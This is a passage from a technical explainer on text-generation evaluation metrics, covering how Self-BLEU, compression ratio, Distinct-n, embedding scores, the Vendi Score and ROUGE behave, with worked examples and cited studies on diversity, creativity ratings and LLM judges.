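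In ordinary BLEU, extra references help because they cover more of the valid answers. *BLEUBERI* found that BLEU agreed better with human preferences as the number of references grew. In Self-BLEU, the number of references depends on the sample size, which varies widely between studies, so their scores are not on a common scale. Buzzard used five outputs per question, and *A Systematic Characterization* used 10,000 samples. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* notes that Zhu and colleagues' paper does not make the sample size clear, and settles on 1,000 sentences, each scored against the other 999.

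Running time is one reason to use fewer outputs. Nguyen points out that it grows with the square of the number of outputs, so ten times as many take about a hundred times as long.

### The inverse

The usual inversion is 1 − Self-BLEU, which gives 0.41 for the three sentences. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) applies it to several answers to one prompt, using the other answers as references and tokenizing with the model's own tokenizer. Gao and colleagues report an inverse in ReviewBench so that they can combine it with scores where higher is better.

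Subtracting Self-BLEU from 1 reverses the ranking and keeps every difference the same size, but changes how large the differences look. If one model has a Self-BLEU of 0.02 and another 0.04, the second repeats itself twice as much by this measure, but their inverses, 0.98 and 0.96, look nearly equal. Random words also still score perfectly, which on the inverse scale means maximum diversity.

### Cutting a text into segments

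Self-BLEU needs a set of separate texts. When a model produces one long stream, the researcher has to split it, and where the splits fall affects the score. For example, R followed by B is a single text of 19 tokens. With n up to 2, its Self-BLEU is 0.84 when it is split into its two sentences and 0.72 when it is split into windows of five tokens, with four left over at the end.

*Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, November 2026) shows the same problem in a real experiment. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own output for nine rounds and measured whether its text became less varied. Srivastava calculated Self-BLEU on up to 40 segments from each text, scoring each segment against 10 others, with n-grams up to length 4 and add-one smoothing.

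Srivastava's Self-BLEU result depended on how the texts were cut. For models trained on text sampled at a temperature of 1, cutting at line breaks gave an average fall in Self-BLEU of 0.019 over five repeats of the experiment, but the direction of the change varied between repeats. When Srivastava cut the texts into fixed windows of 50 tokens instead, Self-BLEU fell in all five. The first result would suggest that diversity had not clearly changed, and the second that it had increased.

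One likely reason is that the model writes its own line breaks. If training changes how often it starts a new line, the segments become longer or shorter, and Self-BLEU then reflects segment length as well as repetition. In some other settings, the texts had too few usable segments for a full comparison. Fixed windows remove the variation in segment length, but they also split sentences.

Self-BLEU fell consistently even though the model was getting worse. Over the same nine rounds, the number of different words in texts of equal length dropped by 43%, and perplexity on human text (a measure of how poorly the model predicts each next token) rose to 3.8 times its starting value. The model had lost many rare words and also used the most common ones less. "The" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. Common words supply many of the short phrases that unrelated passages share, so their decline may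 be why the passages overlapped less.

Self-BLEU did detect a more severe collapse. In a separate run, Srivastava trained the model only on text sampled from its most likely next tokens, and Self-BLEU rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Without that restriction, it fell from 0.44 to 0.39. These values aren't comparable with those from the main experiment because this run used n-grams up to length 2 and only the first 80 suitable sentences.

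### Compression ratio and the overlap between scores

In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) asked how many of the common diversity scores are worth reporting. They had six language models summarize 500 articles from each of two news collections, computed a range of scores, and checked which ones were correlated.

Their fastest measure was the *compression ratio*. They joined all of a model's outputs into one file, compressed it with the program gzip, and divided the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. On the CNN/Daily Mail collection, the ratio was 2.28 for human summaries, 2.36 for GPT-4's, and 2.72 for StableLM's, the most repetitive model by this measure.

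The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most of the other scores based on repeated words and phrases, including a variant of Distinct-n that adds up the shares of distinct n-grams for n from 1 to 4, so a researcher who reports the ratio learns little more by adding those scores. The ratio is also much faster to compute than scores that compare outputs in pairs. Shaib and colleagues estimated that the pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for a set of about 50,000 instructions. However, gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes of text, or about 5,500 English words, for an earlier copy. In a larger file, it misses repetition between distant outputs, so shuffling the outputs can change the ratio.

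Self-BLEU was an exception, correlating only weakly with the compression ratio. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting both because they seem to measure different things, but the evidence for this is thin. Summaries of different articles rarely share four words in a row, and on CNN/Daily Mail four of the six models had a Self-BLEU of 0.002 or less. The other two, Mistral and StableBeluga, scored 0.036 and 0.047. A score that is almost zero for most systems will correlate weakly with nearly anything, whether or not it measures something distinct. Self-BLEU may be more informative for several answers to one prompt, which are more likely to overlap.

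Length complicates all these comparisons. The full news articles, averaging 452 words, had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. A higher ratio indicates more repetition, so the full articles score as more repetitive simply because they are longer. Shaib and colleagues found that scores related to Distinct-n depended strongly on length and Self-BLEU only weakly. They advise reporting the average length next to any diversity score.

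They also tried cutting every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article. Self-BLEU then fell to 0 for Mistral and StableBeluga, which had been the most repetitive models. Llama-2 and StableLM became the most repetitive, with scores of 0.001. The phrases that Mistral and StableBeluga repeated were probably near the ends of their summaries, where truncation removed them. Cutting to a common length is also awkward for a public ranking, because a new system with shorter outputs changes the cut-off for all the others.

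The comparison is cleaner when the texts are already similar in length. Shaib and colleagues rescored essays from an earlier experiment in which people wrote alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with a version of it trained to follow instructions. The essays averaged 375, 372 and 370 words, respectively. The compression ratio rose from 2.90 to 2.94 and 3.06, and Self-BLEU from 0.018 to 0.020 and 0.022, so by both measures the essays written with the instruction-trained model were the least varied. Shaib and colleagues did not ask people to judge the diversity of the texts, so their results show which scores agree with one another, but not which are right.

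Later work suggests that comparing texts of equal length is not enough, because the result can depend on the length chosen. In Srivastava's main experiment, the model after nine rounds used more distinct words than the original in samples of up to 1,000 words, but fewer in samples of 8,000 words or more. All five repeats agreed at both the short and long lengths. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting several measures, some sensitive to rare words and others to common ones, at a stated text length and alongside a separate measure of quality.

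## Whether diversity scores track wording, meaning or creativity

Two diversity scores can agree and both be wrong, so to find out what a score measures, researchers need to test it on texts whose variety they already know or compare it with human ratings. Tevet and Berant did both, in two tests that later studies have built on.

### One test of temperature and one of content

The first test varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. Language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. The tasks were ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt. A metric passed if its scores rose with the temperature.

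Crowdworkers wrote the texts for the second test. Each gave five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then chose one and rephrased it five times. For each task, this produced 100 sets with several ideas and 100 with a single idea, much like the two sets of Saturday plans. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and each set in both tests received ten ratings.

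The table gives Spearman's ρ between each score and the quantity that varied. Distinct-n is an average over n from 1 to 5. Sentence-BERT is a neural network that produces one embedding per sentence, and the score based on it is higher when the embeddings in a set are less alike.

| Task | Temperature: Distinct-n | Temperature: Sentence-BERT | Temperature: people | Content: Distinct-n | Content: Sentence-BERT | Content: people |
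|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replies | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Three-word prompts | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

On every task, Distinct-n followed temperature more closely than the human raters did, and followed content much less closely.

The content figures understate how well the scores separated the sets. The sets came in only two kinds, so even a metric that separated them perfectly would reach a ρ of only about 0.87, unless some of its scores were tied. The raters' 0.85 on story endings is therefore close to the maximum. Tevet and Berant also found the cut-off on each score that best sorted the sets into the two kinds. Depending on the task, the best cut-off sorted 67% to 77% of sets correctly for Distinct-n and 81% to 95% for the human ratings, compared with 50% for guessing.

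Some of Distinct-n's success at measuring content diversity is probably indirect, since different ideas usually need different words. To remove this effect, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets and selected 3,000 in which those with high and low content diversity had nearly the same distribution of Distinct-n scores. This made Distinct-n's correlation with content diversity zero by design. The correlation was still between 0.53 and 0.73 for Sentence-BERT, and between 0.70 and 0.84 for human ratings on a sample of these sets.

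### What temperature changes

In the first test, people's diversity ratings followed temperature less closely than Distinct-n did. If a higher temperature made a model express more varied ideas, the ratings should have followed it at least as closely. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly affects form.

One of their examples is a story about a man who sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, most of the model's endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, they included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." That ending adds several new n-grams to the set but little new meaning.

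Another possible explanation is that raters gave some sets low diversity scores because the text was garbled. Tevet and Berant had seen this happen in a pilot study, so they had each worker rate the quality of one response first and told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. It is hard to know how well that worked. The models were also small by current standards (GPT-2 wrote the continuations of the three-word prompts), and a model that stays coherent at high temperatures might give a different result.

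More recent human ratings also agree more closely with scores based on embeddings than with those based on word counts. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) had annotators judge the variety of responses by the standards of each task. Across all tasks, Spearman's ρ with the majority judgement was 0.80 for a score based on embeddings, 0.64 for one based on vocabulary and 0.26 for one based on compression. The embedding score's correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 between task categories. The compression score had a higher correlation within six of the seven categories than across all of them together, possibly because response lengths differ between tasks and longer texts compress more.

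### The Vendi Score

The *Vendi Score*, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), uses the similarities between texts to estimate how many effectively different items a set contains. A set of ten answers scores 1 if they are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common.

The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of items, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. We divide the table by the number of items and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1, and each large one corresponds roughly to a group of similar items. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

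$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If nine of ten answers are identical and the tenth is unrelated to them, the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros, and the Vendi Score is 1.38. The score is below 2 because one of the two different answers is rare.

A later version adds an order setting, q, which controls how much rare items count. The formula above uses an order of 1. For the same ten answers, an order of 0.5 gives a score of 1.60 and an infinite order gives 1.11. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

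The Vendi Score depends on how the researcher chooses to measure similarity. It measures content if the researcher compares embeddings, but it is another measure of wording if they count shared n-grams.

### Twelve metrics on everyday sentences

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 diversity metrics on a task in which a model writes ordinary sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch". It compared pairs of four-sentence sets and checked how often each metric matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on which set was more diverse.

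The researchers used GPT-4o as the standard, but when they asked it which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second in 87% of pairs, even though they had randomly swapped the order. They switched to asking it to score each set from 1 to 5, averaged five attempts, and dropped pairs whose averages differed by less than 0.5. Five people with linguistic training then judged 70 pairs. They agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average, but only moderately with one another.

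On sentences by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU with n up to 3 agreed with GPT-4o on 48.4% of pairs, no better than chance. A Vendi Score with embeddings and an order of 0.5 agreed on 80.7%, about as often as the people did, though the people judged different pairs. The improvement came from the embeddings, since the same Vendi Score with n-gram counts agreed on only 49.2%. A plain average of embedding similarities agreed on 76.9%.

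The 48.4% figure combines very different results from two kinds of pairs. About half contained well-formed sentences, and the rest contained sentences that the researchers had deliberately spoiled by asking for nonsense or shuffling words.

| Metric | Well-formed pairs | Spoiled pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, n up to 3 | 73.5% | 27.6% | 48.4% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% | 64.0% |
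| Vendi Score, embeddings | 80.2% | 81.1% | 80.7% |

Self-BLEU was fairly accurate on well-formed sentences, nearly matching the embeddings. On spoiled ones, it was right only 27.6% of the time, much worse than chance. Its overall figure would have been higher if the test had included more well-formed pairs. The embedding-based Vendi Score had almost no advantage on a second task, in which models explain why a statement makes no sense. It agreed with GPT-4o on 77.4% of pairs, compared with 77.3% for Self-BLEU.

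The human check covered only well-formed sets. For the spoiled sets, the standard is GPT-4o's judgement, under instructions that variety should not compromise realism and common sense. Most readers would probably accept that definition, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people apply it to shuffled sentences the way GPT-4o does.

### Shuffled words and nonsense

Shuffling shows why Self-BLEU fails. Reversing the word order of R gives "low are costs the and good is plan the", which has the same words as R but shares no bigram with it. With n up to 2 and no smoothing, the Self-BLEU of the two texts is 0, so the inverse score, 1 − Self-BLEU, is 1, the maximum.

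Zhang and colleagues report the same effect in their average scores. The second row of the table comes from sets in which three of the four sentences mean the same thing. Self-BLEU is inverted, and both Self-BLEU and Distinct-4 range from 0 to 100. Embedding distance is an average over pairs of sentences, and higher values mean more variety.

| Sentences by GPT-4-turbo | Inverted Self-BLEU | Distinct-4 | Embedding distance | Vendi Score, embeddings |
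|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 79.5 | 93.0 | 26.8 | 2.67 |
| Mostly paraphrases | 63.3 | 89.9 | 17.5 | 2.08 |
| Nonsense | 81.0 | 90.3 | 42.0 | 2.59 |
| Nouns and pronouns shuffled | 89.1 | 98.1 | 28.8 | 2.77 |
| All words shuffled | 96.8 | 99.9 | 27.6 | 2.72 |

Every metric gave lower scores to the paraphrases, as it should. But shuffling all the words raised inverted Self-BLEU from 79.5 to 96.8, a bigger change than paraphrasing caused. Shuffling barely changed the embedding scores.

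Embeddings have a different weakness, which is that they can rate nonsense as more diverse. The nonsense sets contain grammatical but absurd sentences, such as one in which a dog throws a party and invites frisbees. These sets raised the embedding distance from 26.8 to 42.0 because each sentence is absurd in its own way. The effect on the Vendi Score is unclear. With an order of 1, it rose from 2.01 to 2.63. With an order of 0.5, the table shows a small fall to 2.59, but a lower order can never give a lower score for the same sets, so at least one of 2.63 and 2.59 must be wrong.

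No score based only on how much the texts differ can avoid this problem completely, because there are more ways to write nonsense than sense. Human ratings may not separate variety from quality either. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had people rate sets of five stories from three training methods. One method did relatively worse on diversity with the human raters than with the automatic measure, and the paper suggests that weak stories lowered its human ratings. It also reports that a measure trained to score diversity matched human ratings better than embedding distance did, especially in ranking the three methods. The ranking result is limited evidence, because a random ranking of three methods would match the human ranking one time in six.

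Despite these problems, crude scores can be good enough for comparing methods. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of system prompts for creative writing, compared five methods on 12 combinations of model and dataset. N-gram scores, embedding scores and an LLM judge led to the same conclusions about which methods gave more varied output. Agreement was lower on individual sets of ten responses, and lowest between the n-gram scores and the judge. The n-gram scores were already close to their maximum for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, while embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of 5. N-gram scores can therefore be used to separate repetitive sets from moderately varied ones, but are much less useful for separating moderately varied sets from very varied ones.

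### Preference tuning in code and stories

The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion about how training affects variety. Developers usually train a model first on example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*) and then towards answers that people prefer (*preference tuning*). Many studies have found that preference tuning makes a model's output less varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on computer programs, where meaning is unusually easy to check.

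The researchers took 108 programming problems and removed the description of what to compute. The models saw only the input format and could write any function that accepts it. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if they returned the same outputs for every test input. The main score was the share of the 32 programs that ran without errors and behaved differently from one another.

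Preference-tuned models used less varied wording than models with only supervised fine-tuning, by 0.83 standard deviations on an n-gram score. Their syntax was also less varied, by 1.30 standard deviations, but their share of working programs with different behaviour was 0.77 standard deviations higher. A researcher who used only n-gram scores would have concluded that preference tuning makes models less diverse, and anyone who relied on that conclusion to get many different working programs would have picked the wrong model.

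In the abstract of a workshop version, Shypula and colleagues write that preference tuning "reduces syntactic diversity while preserving semantic diversity". This is true only if failed programs count against a model. Among programs that ran, those by preference-tuned models duplicated one another's behaviour more often, by 1.31 standard deviations, with no clear change in wording or syntax. Preference tuning made working programs less varied but produced many more of them, and the increase in number outweighed the loss of variety.

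In creative writing, the n-gram result was the opposite. Shypula and colleagues gave the same models 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini judge how much the stories for each prompt differed in concept and theme. After preference tuning, the n-gram score was 1.48 standard deviations higher, but the judged difference in content was 2.39 standard deviations lower. A researcher using only n-gram scores would have concluded that preference tuning makes stories more diverse.

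In raw scores, that rise is small. Preference tuning raised one 8-billion-parameter model's n-gram score (EAD with n = 4) from 98.5 to 99.1 out of 100, while the judged difference in content fell from 60 to 25. Almost any fluent text scores near the maximum with n = 4. Because the models differ so little on this score, a rise of about half a point can still be large in standard deviations. Karouzos and colleagues also found that EAD rose after further training while differences in meaning shrank.

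Shypula and colleagues also report that variety in the stories increased once they took quality into account, as it did for programs. This result is less secure, because the raw scores show the combined measure rising in only four of the nine comparisons from a model with supervised fine-tuning to its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning, a common method of preference tuning.

### New wording and creative wording

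Some studies measure creativity by the variety or novelty of wording. The usual definitions of creativity require a work to be effective or valuable as well as original, and a count of new phrases can at best measure originality.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested one such measure, *n-gram novelty*, which is higher for phrases that do not occur in a large collection of existing text. Expert writers closely read passages by people and by language models, and made 8,618 annotations of how original the expressions were and whether they made sense. The experts were more likely to judge an expression creative if it had higher n-gram novelty, but they considered only about 9% of the most novel quarter creative. That could still be well above average if creative expressions are rare overall, so the measure may carry some information, but it is clearly a poor way to pick out creative phrases.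 The researchers also found that expressions with higher novelty tended to fit their context less well in text by open-source models, though they did not find this in human writing.

### Two story studies with different results

Two studies of short stories seem to disagree about whether automatic metrics can measure creativity at all.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi compared 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked 115 people to rate the stories on creativity and ten related qualities, and computed seven automatic metrics. Most correlations between metrics and ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text cannot be found on the web, correlated with rated creativity at ρ =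 0.07. EAD's correlations with originality and surprise were weak, negative and not statistically significant. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and how richly detailed people found a story.

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) had 60 people and 60 models write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. The human stories scored higher on automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity. Two trained raters also found them more creative, and the researchers conclude that expert ratings generally agree with the metrics.

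They also collected ratings from 96 untrained people and three LLM judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4). The table gives the average creativity ratings out of 5, followed by coefficients from a regression that predicts each group's ratings from the metrics. A positive coefficient means ratings rose with the metric when the other metrics stayed the same.

| Raters | Human stories | Model stories | Semantic diversity | Lexical diversity | Number of different words |
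|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 3.58 | 2.33 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 96 untrained raters | 2.45 | 3.65 | −0.32 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Three LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

*Semantic diversity* here is the average embedding distance between a story and all other stories with the same three words. *Lexical diversity* is Distinct-n within a single story, averaged over n from 1 to 5.

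The agreement with the trained raters comes almost entirely from semantic diversity. The coefficients for surprise and novelty were 0.09 and −0.03. Lexical diversity had little relation to any group's ratings. The two studies largely agree that scores like Distinct-n are nearly unrelated to how creative readers find a story. They disagree mainly about embeddings, and several differences between the studies could explain this.

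Tutone and colleagues' embedding score measured how much the sentences within one story differ from each other. A story can score high because it wanders, and the score had a weak negative correlation with rated creativity. Ismayilzada and colleagues measured how much a story differs from other stories on the same theme, which is much closer to what people mean by original. Tutone and colleagues could not easily have done this, because each of their stories had its own prompt.

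At a few hundred words, EAD is almost the same as Distinct-1, so it falls as a story gets longer. Among the human-written stories, EAD had its strongest negative correlations with detail and creativity. If readers prefer longer, more detailed stories, length rather than repeated words could explain these correlations.

The raters in the study by Tutone and colleagues ranged from professors to people with no academic background, and each story had 2.2 ratings on average. The raters were closer to the untrained group than to the trained one. More than 90% were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian translation, so some of them probably judged the translation rather than the text the metrics measured.

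Averages of only a few ratings are also noisy, which weakens any correlation with them. If two people's ratings of the same story correlate at 0.3, the average of 2.2 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.49, and a true correlation of 0.5 with a metric would show up as about 0.35. This much noise can hide a weak relationship but could not reduce a strong one to between −0.2 and 0.2.

**How much the human and model stories differed** may matter most. Whether a person or a model wrote a story accounts for about 46% of the variation in the trained raters' creativity scores, by our calculation from the averages and standard deviations that Ismayilzada and colleagues report. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, it accounts for less than 1%, because people rated the human stories (3.16) and model stories (3.27) almost equally.

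Any metric that separates human stories from model stories will therefore correlate with the trained raters' scores, even if it cannot tell a good human story from a bad one. Embedding distance does separate them, because the models reused the same themes, such as magical transformations. The models also repeated stock phrases: "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in their stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the human ones. The trained raters had to guess who had written each story they scored, and they were right 94% of the time. Any dislike of the models' style would also have raised the correlation. Calculating the correlation separately for human and model stories, as Tutone and colleagues did, would show how much of it remains within each group.

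The models and writers also differed. Ismayilzada and colleagues included models with as few as one billion parameters, and none newer than 2024. Tutone and colleagues used leading models from late 2025. The human writers in Tutone's study had chosen to post fiction online, while those in the other study were crowdworkers writing five sentences. Newer models may have caught up with amateur writers, but the two studies cannot show this because almost everything else changed too.

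### LLM judges and model-written stories

Both studies found that LLM judges rate model-written stories above human ones, even when the judges aren't told who wrote them. The three judges in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues scored model stories 1.85 points higher out of 5. The single judge that Tutone and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B, gave model stories higher scores on all 11 qualities. For creativity, it gave every model story 5 out of 5 and human stories an average of 4.90, so its creativity scores can't be used to rank the models.

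A preference for elaborate writing would explain the results better than self-preference, as Tutone and colleagues call it, because Llama had written none of the stories it judged. Llama's creativity ratings were most closely related to its own ratings for detail. In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, the number of different words in a story was the strongest positive predictor of the judges' ratings, and the models wrote longer stories.

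Untrained readers in the first study shared this preference, though less strongly, with a gap of 1.19 points. The judges are therefore badly wrong by the trained raters' standard, but by ordinary readers' standard they only exaggerate a shared preference. Tutone and colleagues' raters saw no significant difference in creativity between the two groups, so the judge in that study was not simply reproducing popular taste.

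An LLM judge can still be useful where all the texts come from models. *Death of the Novel(ty)* found that an LLM judge's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than an n-gram measure, on a dataset separate from its own annotations. Zhang and colleagues compared only model-written sentences, so a general preference for model writing could not have favoured either set in a pair. A preference for elaborate wording could still favour one set if its model or training method produces more elaborate sentences.

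## ROUGE: word overlap with a reference

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference. Lin (2004) introduced it in *ROUGE* for scoring summaries, and it is still the standard choice for that task. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed recent conference papers on summarization and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%.

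ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words, so it is the same as token recall, which is 1 for B and 0.11 for A. ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. B contains seven of R's eight bigrams and scores 0.88, while A contains none and scores 0. Many later papers report F1 instead of recall, which lowers B's ROUGE-2 to 0.82.

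### The longest common subsequence

ROUGE-L uses the *longest common subsequence*, or LCS, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Other words may come in between. If the LCS has L words, the reference m and the output n, then recall is L/m, precision is L/n, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

A program finds L by filling in a table. The cell in row i and column j holds the length of the LCS of the reference's first i words and the output's first j words:

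$$c(i,j) = \begin{cases} c(i-1,\,j-1)+1 & \text{if the two words match} \\ \max\big(c(i-1,\,j),\ c(i,\,j-1)\big) & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

Cells outside the table count as 0. One of Lin's examples has the reference "police killed the gunman" and the output "the gunman kill police":

| | the | gunman | kill | police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **police** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **killed** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
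| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **gunman** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last cell gives L = 2, the length of "the gunman", so ROUGE-L is 2/4, or 0.5. The output "police kill the gunman" has an LCS of three words and scores 0.75. ROUGE-2 gives both outputs the same score, because "the gunman" is the only bigram that either shares with the reference.

However, ROUGE-L counts only one sequence. "The gunman police killed" contains two correct word pairs, but the pairs are in the wrong order. The LCS can include only one of them, so this output also scores 0.5.

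### What the negation and the paraphrase score

B contains all nine words of R in the same order, with "not" inserted, so their LCS has nine words. The LCS of A and R is the single word "is". ROUGE-L therefore gives the same F1 scores as plain word counting, 0.95 for B and 0.12 for A. The contradiction, B, scores about eight times as high as the paraphrase, A.

Inserting "not" can reverse a claim, but it lowers only precision, and the effect shrinks as the text gets longer. In a 100-word text that otherwise matches its reference exactly, one added "not" leaves F1 at 0.995. ROUGE also undervalues paraphrases. It can't match "cheap" with "costs are low", so A gets no credit for its meaning.

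ROUGE can give more credit for common words than for shared meaning. The sentence "the weather is cold and the roads are icy" is unrelated to R but shares "the", "is", "and", "the" and "are" with it in the same order. Its ROUGE-L is 5/9, or 0.56, almost five times A's score. Common words are probably a large part of why answers to unrelated questions scored more than half as much as real ones in the test by Krishnappa and colleagues. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) sum up the problem as the difference between asking "did you use similar wording?" and "is it correct?"

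### Why ROUGE agreed with people in 2004

Lin tested ROUGE on summaries from the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 to 2003, a series of evaluations sponsored by the US standards institute NIST. For summaries of single documents, the systems' average ROUGE-L scores correlated strongly with their average human scores, with a Pearson's r of 0.83 for 12 systems in 2001 and 0.99 for 14 systems in 2002. The correlation was weaker for 100-word summaries of several documents at once, at 0.49 to 0.62 with one reference.

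Several features of these tests suited ROUGE. The correlations were at the system level, where random errors in the scores of individual texts mostly cancel. The summaries also had set lengths, such as about 100 words, so a system could not raise its recall by writing more. Most importantly, the human judges compared each summary with one written by a person and marked how much of its content was covered, which is close to what recall measures. Lin's results are good evidence that ROUGE can estimate coverage of a reference, but much weaker evidence that it can judge whether a text is true, well argued or well written.

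### Length

Adding words to an output can raise its recall, but each added word that doesn't match lowers its precision. The table shows ROUGE-L for outputs of different lengths, all scored against R.

| Output | Tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the plan is good" | 4 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| R itself | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R, then A | 17 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.69 |
| R, then A, then B | 27 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

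Recall therefore favours long outputs, precision favours short ones, and F1 favours outputs about as long as the reference. If an output has n words and its reference has m, with n > m, F1 cannot exceed 2m/(m + n), however good the output is. A 300-word chatbot response scored against a 50-word reference can get at most 0.29.

### One reference and several

A single reference shows only one person's way of doing the task. Casola and colleagues took three collections in which several people had summarized the same documents, and scored each human summary against the others. Average ROUGE-L ranged from 24.9 to 28.5 out of 100 across the collections, even though all of these summaries were meant to be good enough to serve as references.

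The choice of reference also affects how models rank. Casola and colleagues repeatedly drew one human summary per document at random, scored every system against those summaries, and compared the resulting rankings. For ROUGE, the correlation between rankings ranged from very weak to moderate on two of the three collections. It was high on the third, possibly because its summaries were very short. Two research groups with equally good references could therefore disagree about which model is better.

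With several references, it is common to take either the highest score against any one of them, as Lin did, or the average. Suppose we add a second reference, "this proposal is good since it is cheap". A shares six words with it, in the same order, so A's ROUGE-L against this reference is 0.75, while B's is 0.22.

| | R only | Highest of two | Average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the paraphrase | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
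| B, the contradiction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

The extra reference raises the paraphrase's score a great deal, but not above B's. B still closely matches R, and because ROUGE takes the highest score across references, adding one can never lower B's result. For the same reason, scores tend to rise with the number of references, as they do in Self-BLEU.

Casola and colleagues found that, on a collection of news summaries, ROUGE needed five to ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one, when the highest score across references was used. Averaging the scores was more stable, and with more than three references, average ROUGE-L was more consistent than BERTScore.

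A consistent metric can still disagree with people. The researchers also had three trained raters judge summaries that four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote of 48 documents from 12 genres. For individual summaries, ROUGE scores correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings, and extra references did not help. One likely reason is that the models' summaries were about as good as the references, so differing from a reference was no longer a sign of lower quality. Claude's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.54 for the human ones.

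Comparing text with a reference is harder for open-ended tasks, because good answers can differ in content as well as wording. ReviewBench, for example, uses ROUGE to compare machine-written peer reviews with human ones, though two competent reviewers may criticize different parts of a paper.

### Settings that change the score

"ROUGE-L" can refer to several different calculations.

**Recall or F1.** Lin's formula for ROUGE-L can weight precision and recall in any proportion, but the Document Understanding Conferences used recall alone. A text consisting of R followed by B has a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.64.

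**Stemming** removes word endings, so that "kill" matches "killed". In Lin's example, it raises the ROUGE-L of "police kill the gunman" from 0.75 to 1. Stemming is off by default in TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score*, but the example command for Google Research's *ROUGE score* turns it on.

**Common words.** Lin also tried removing stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". On one set of multi-document summaries, this raised ROUGE-1's correlation with human scores from 0.48 to 0.86. Removing them would also reduce the weather sentence's score to 0. But many stopword lists include "not", and removing it leaves B and R with exactly the same remaining words. According to its documentation, Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* package omits stopword removal because the developers could not replicate the original precisely.

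**Sentence splitting.** Lin defined a separate version of ROUGE-L for summaries with several sentences, which the Google package calls ROUGE-Lsum. It finds the longest common subsequence between each reference sentence and every output sentence, then counts the reference words that appear in at least one of these subsequences. For example, if a reference sentence has five words, and one output sentence matches the first and second while another matches the first, third and fifth, the combined match is four words out of five.

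ROUGE-Lsum is less sensitive to sentence order than ordinary ROUGE-L, but the Google package splits text into sentences only at line breaks unless the user turns on automatic splitting. For example, the reference might be "the plan is good. the costs are low." and the output might have the same two sentences in reverse order. If each sentence is on its own line, ROUGE-Lsum is 1. Without line breaks or automatic splitting, the package treats each text as one sentence and the score is 0.5, the same as ordinary ROUGE-L.

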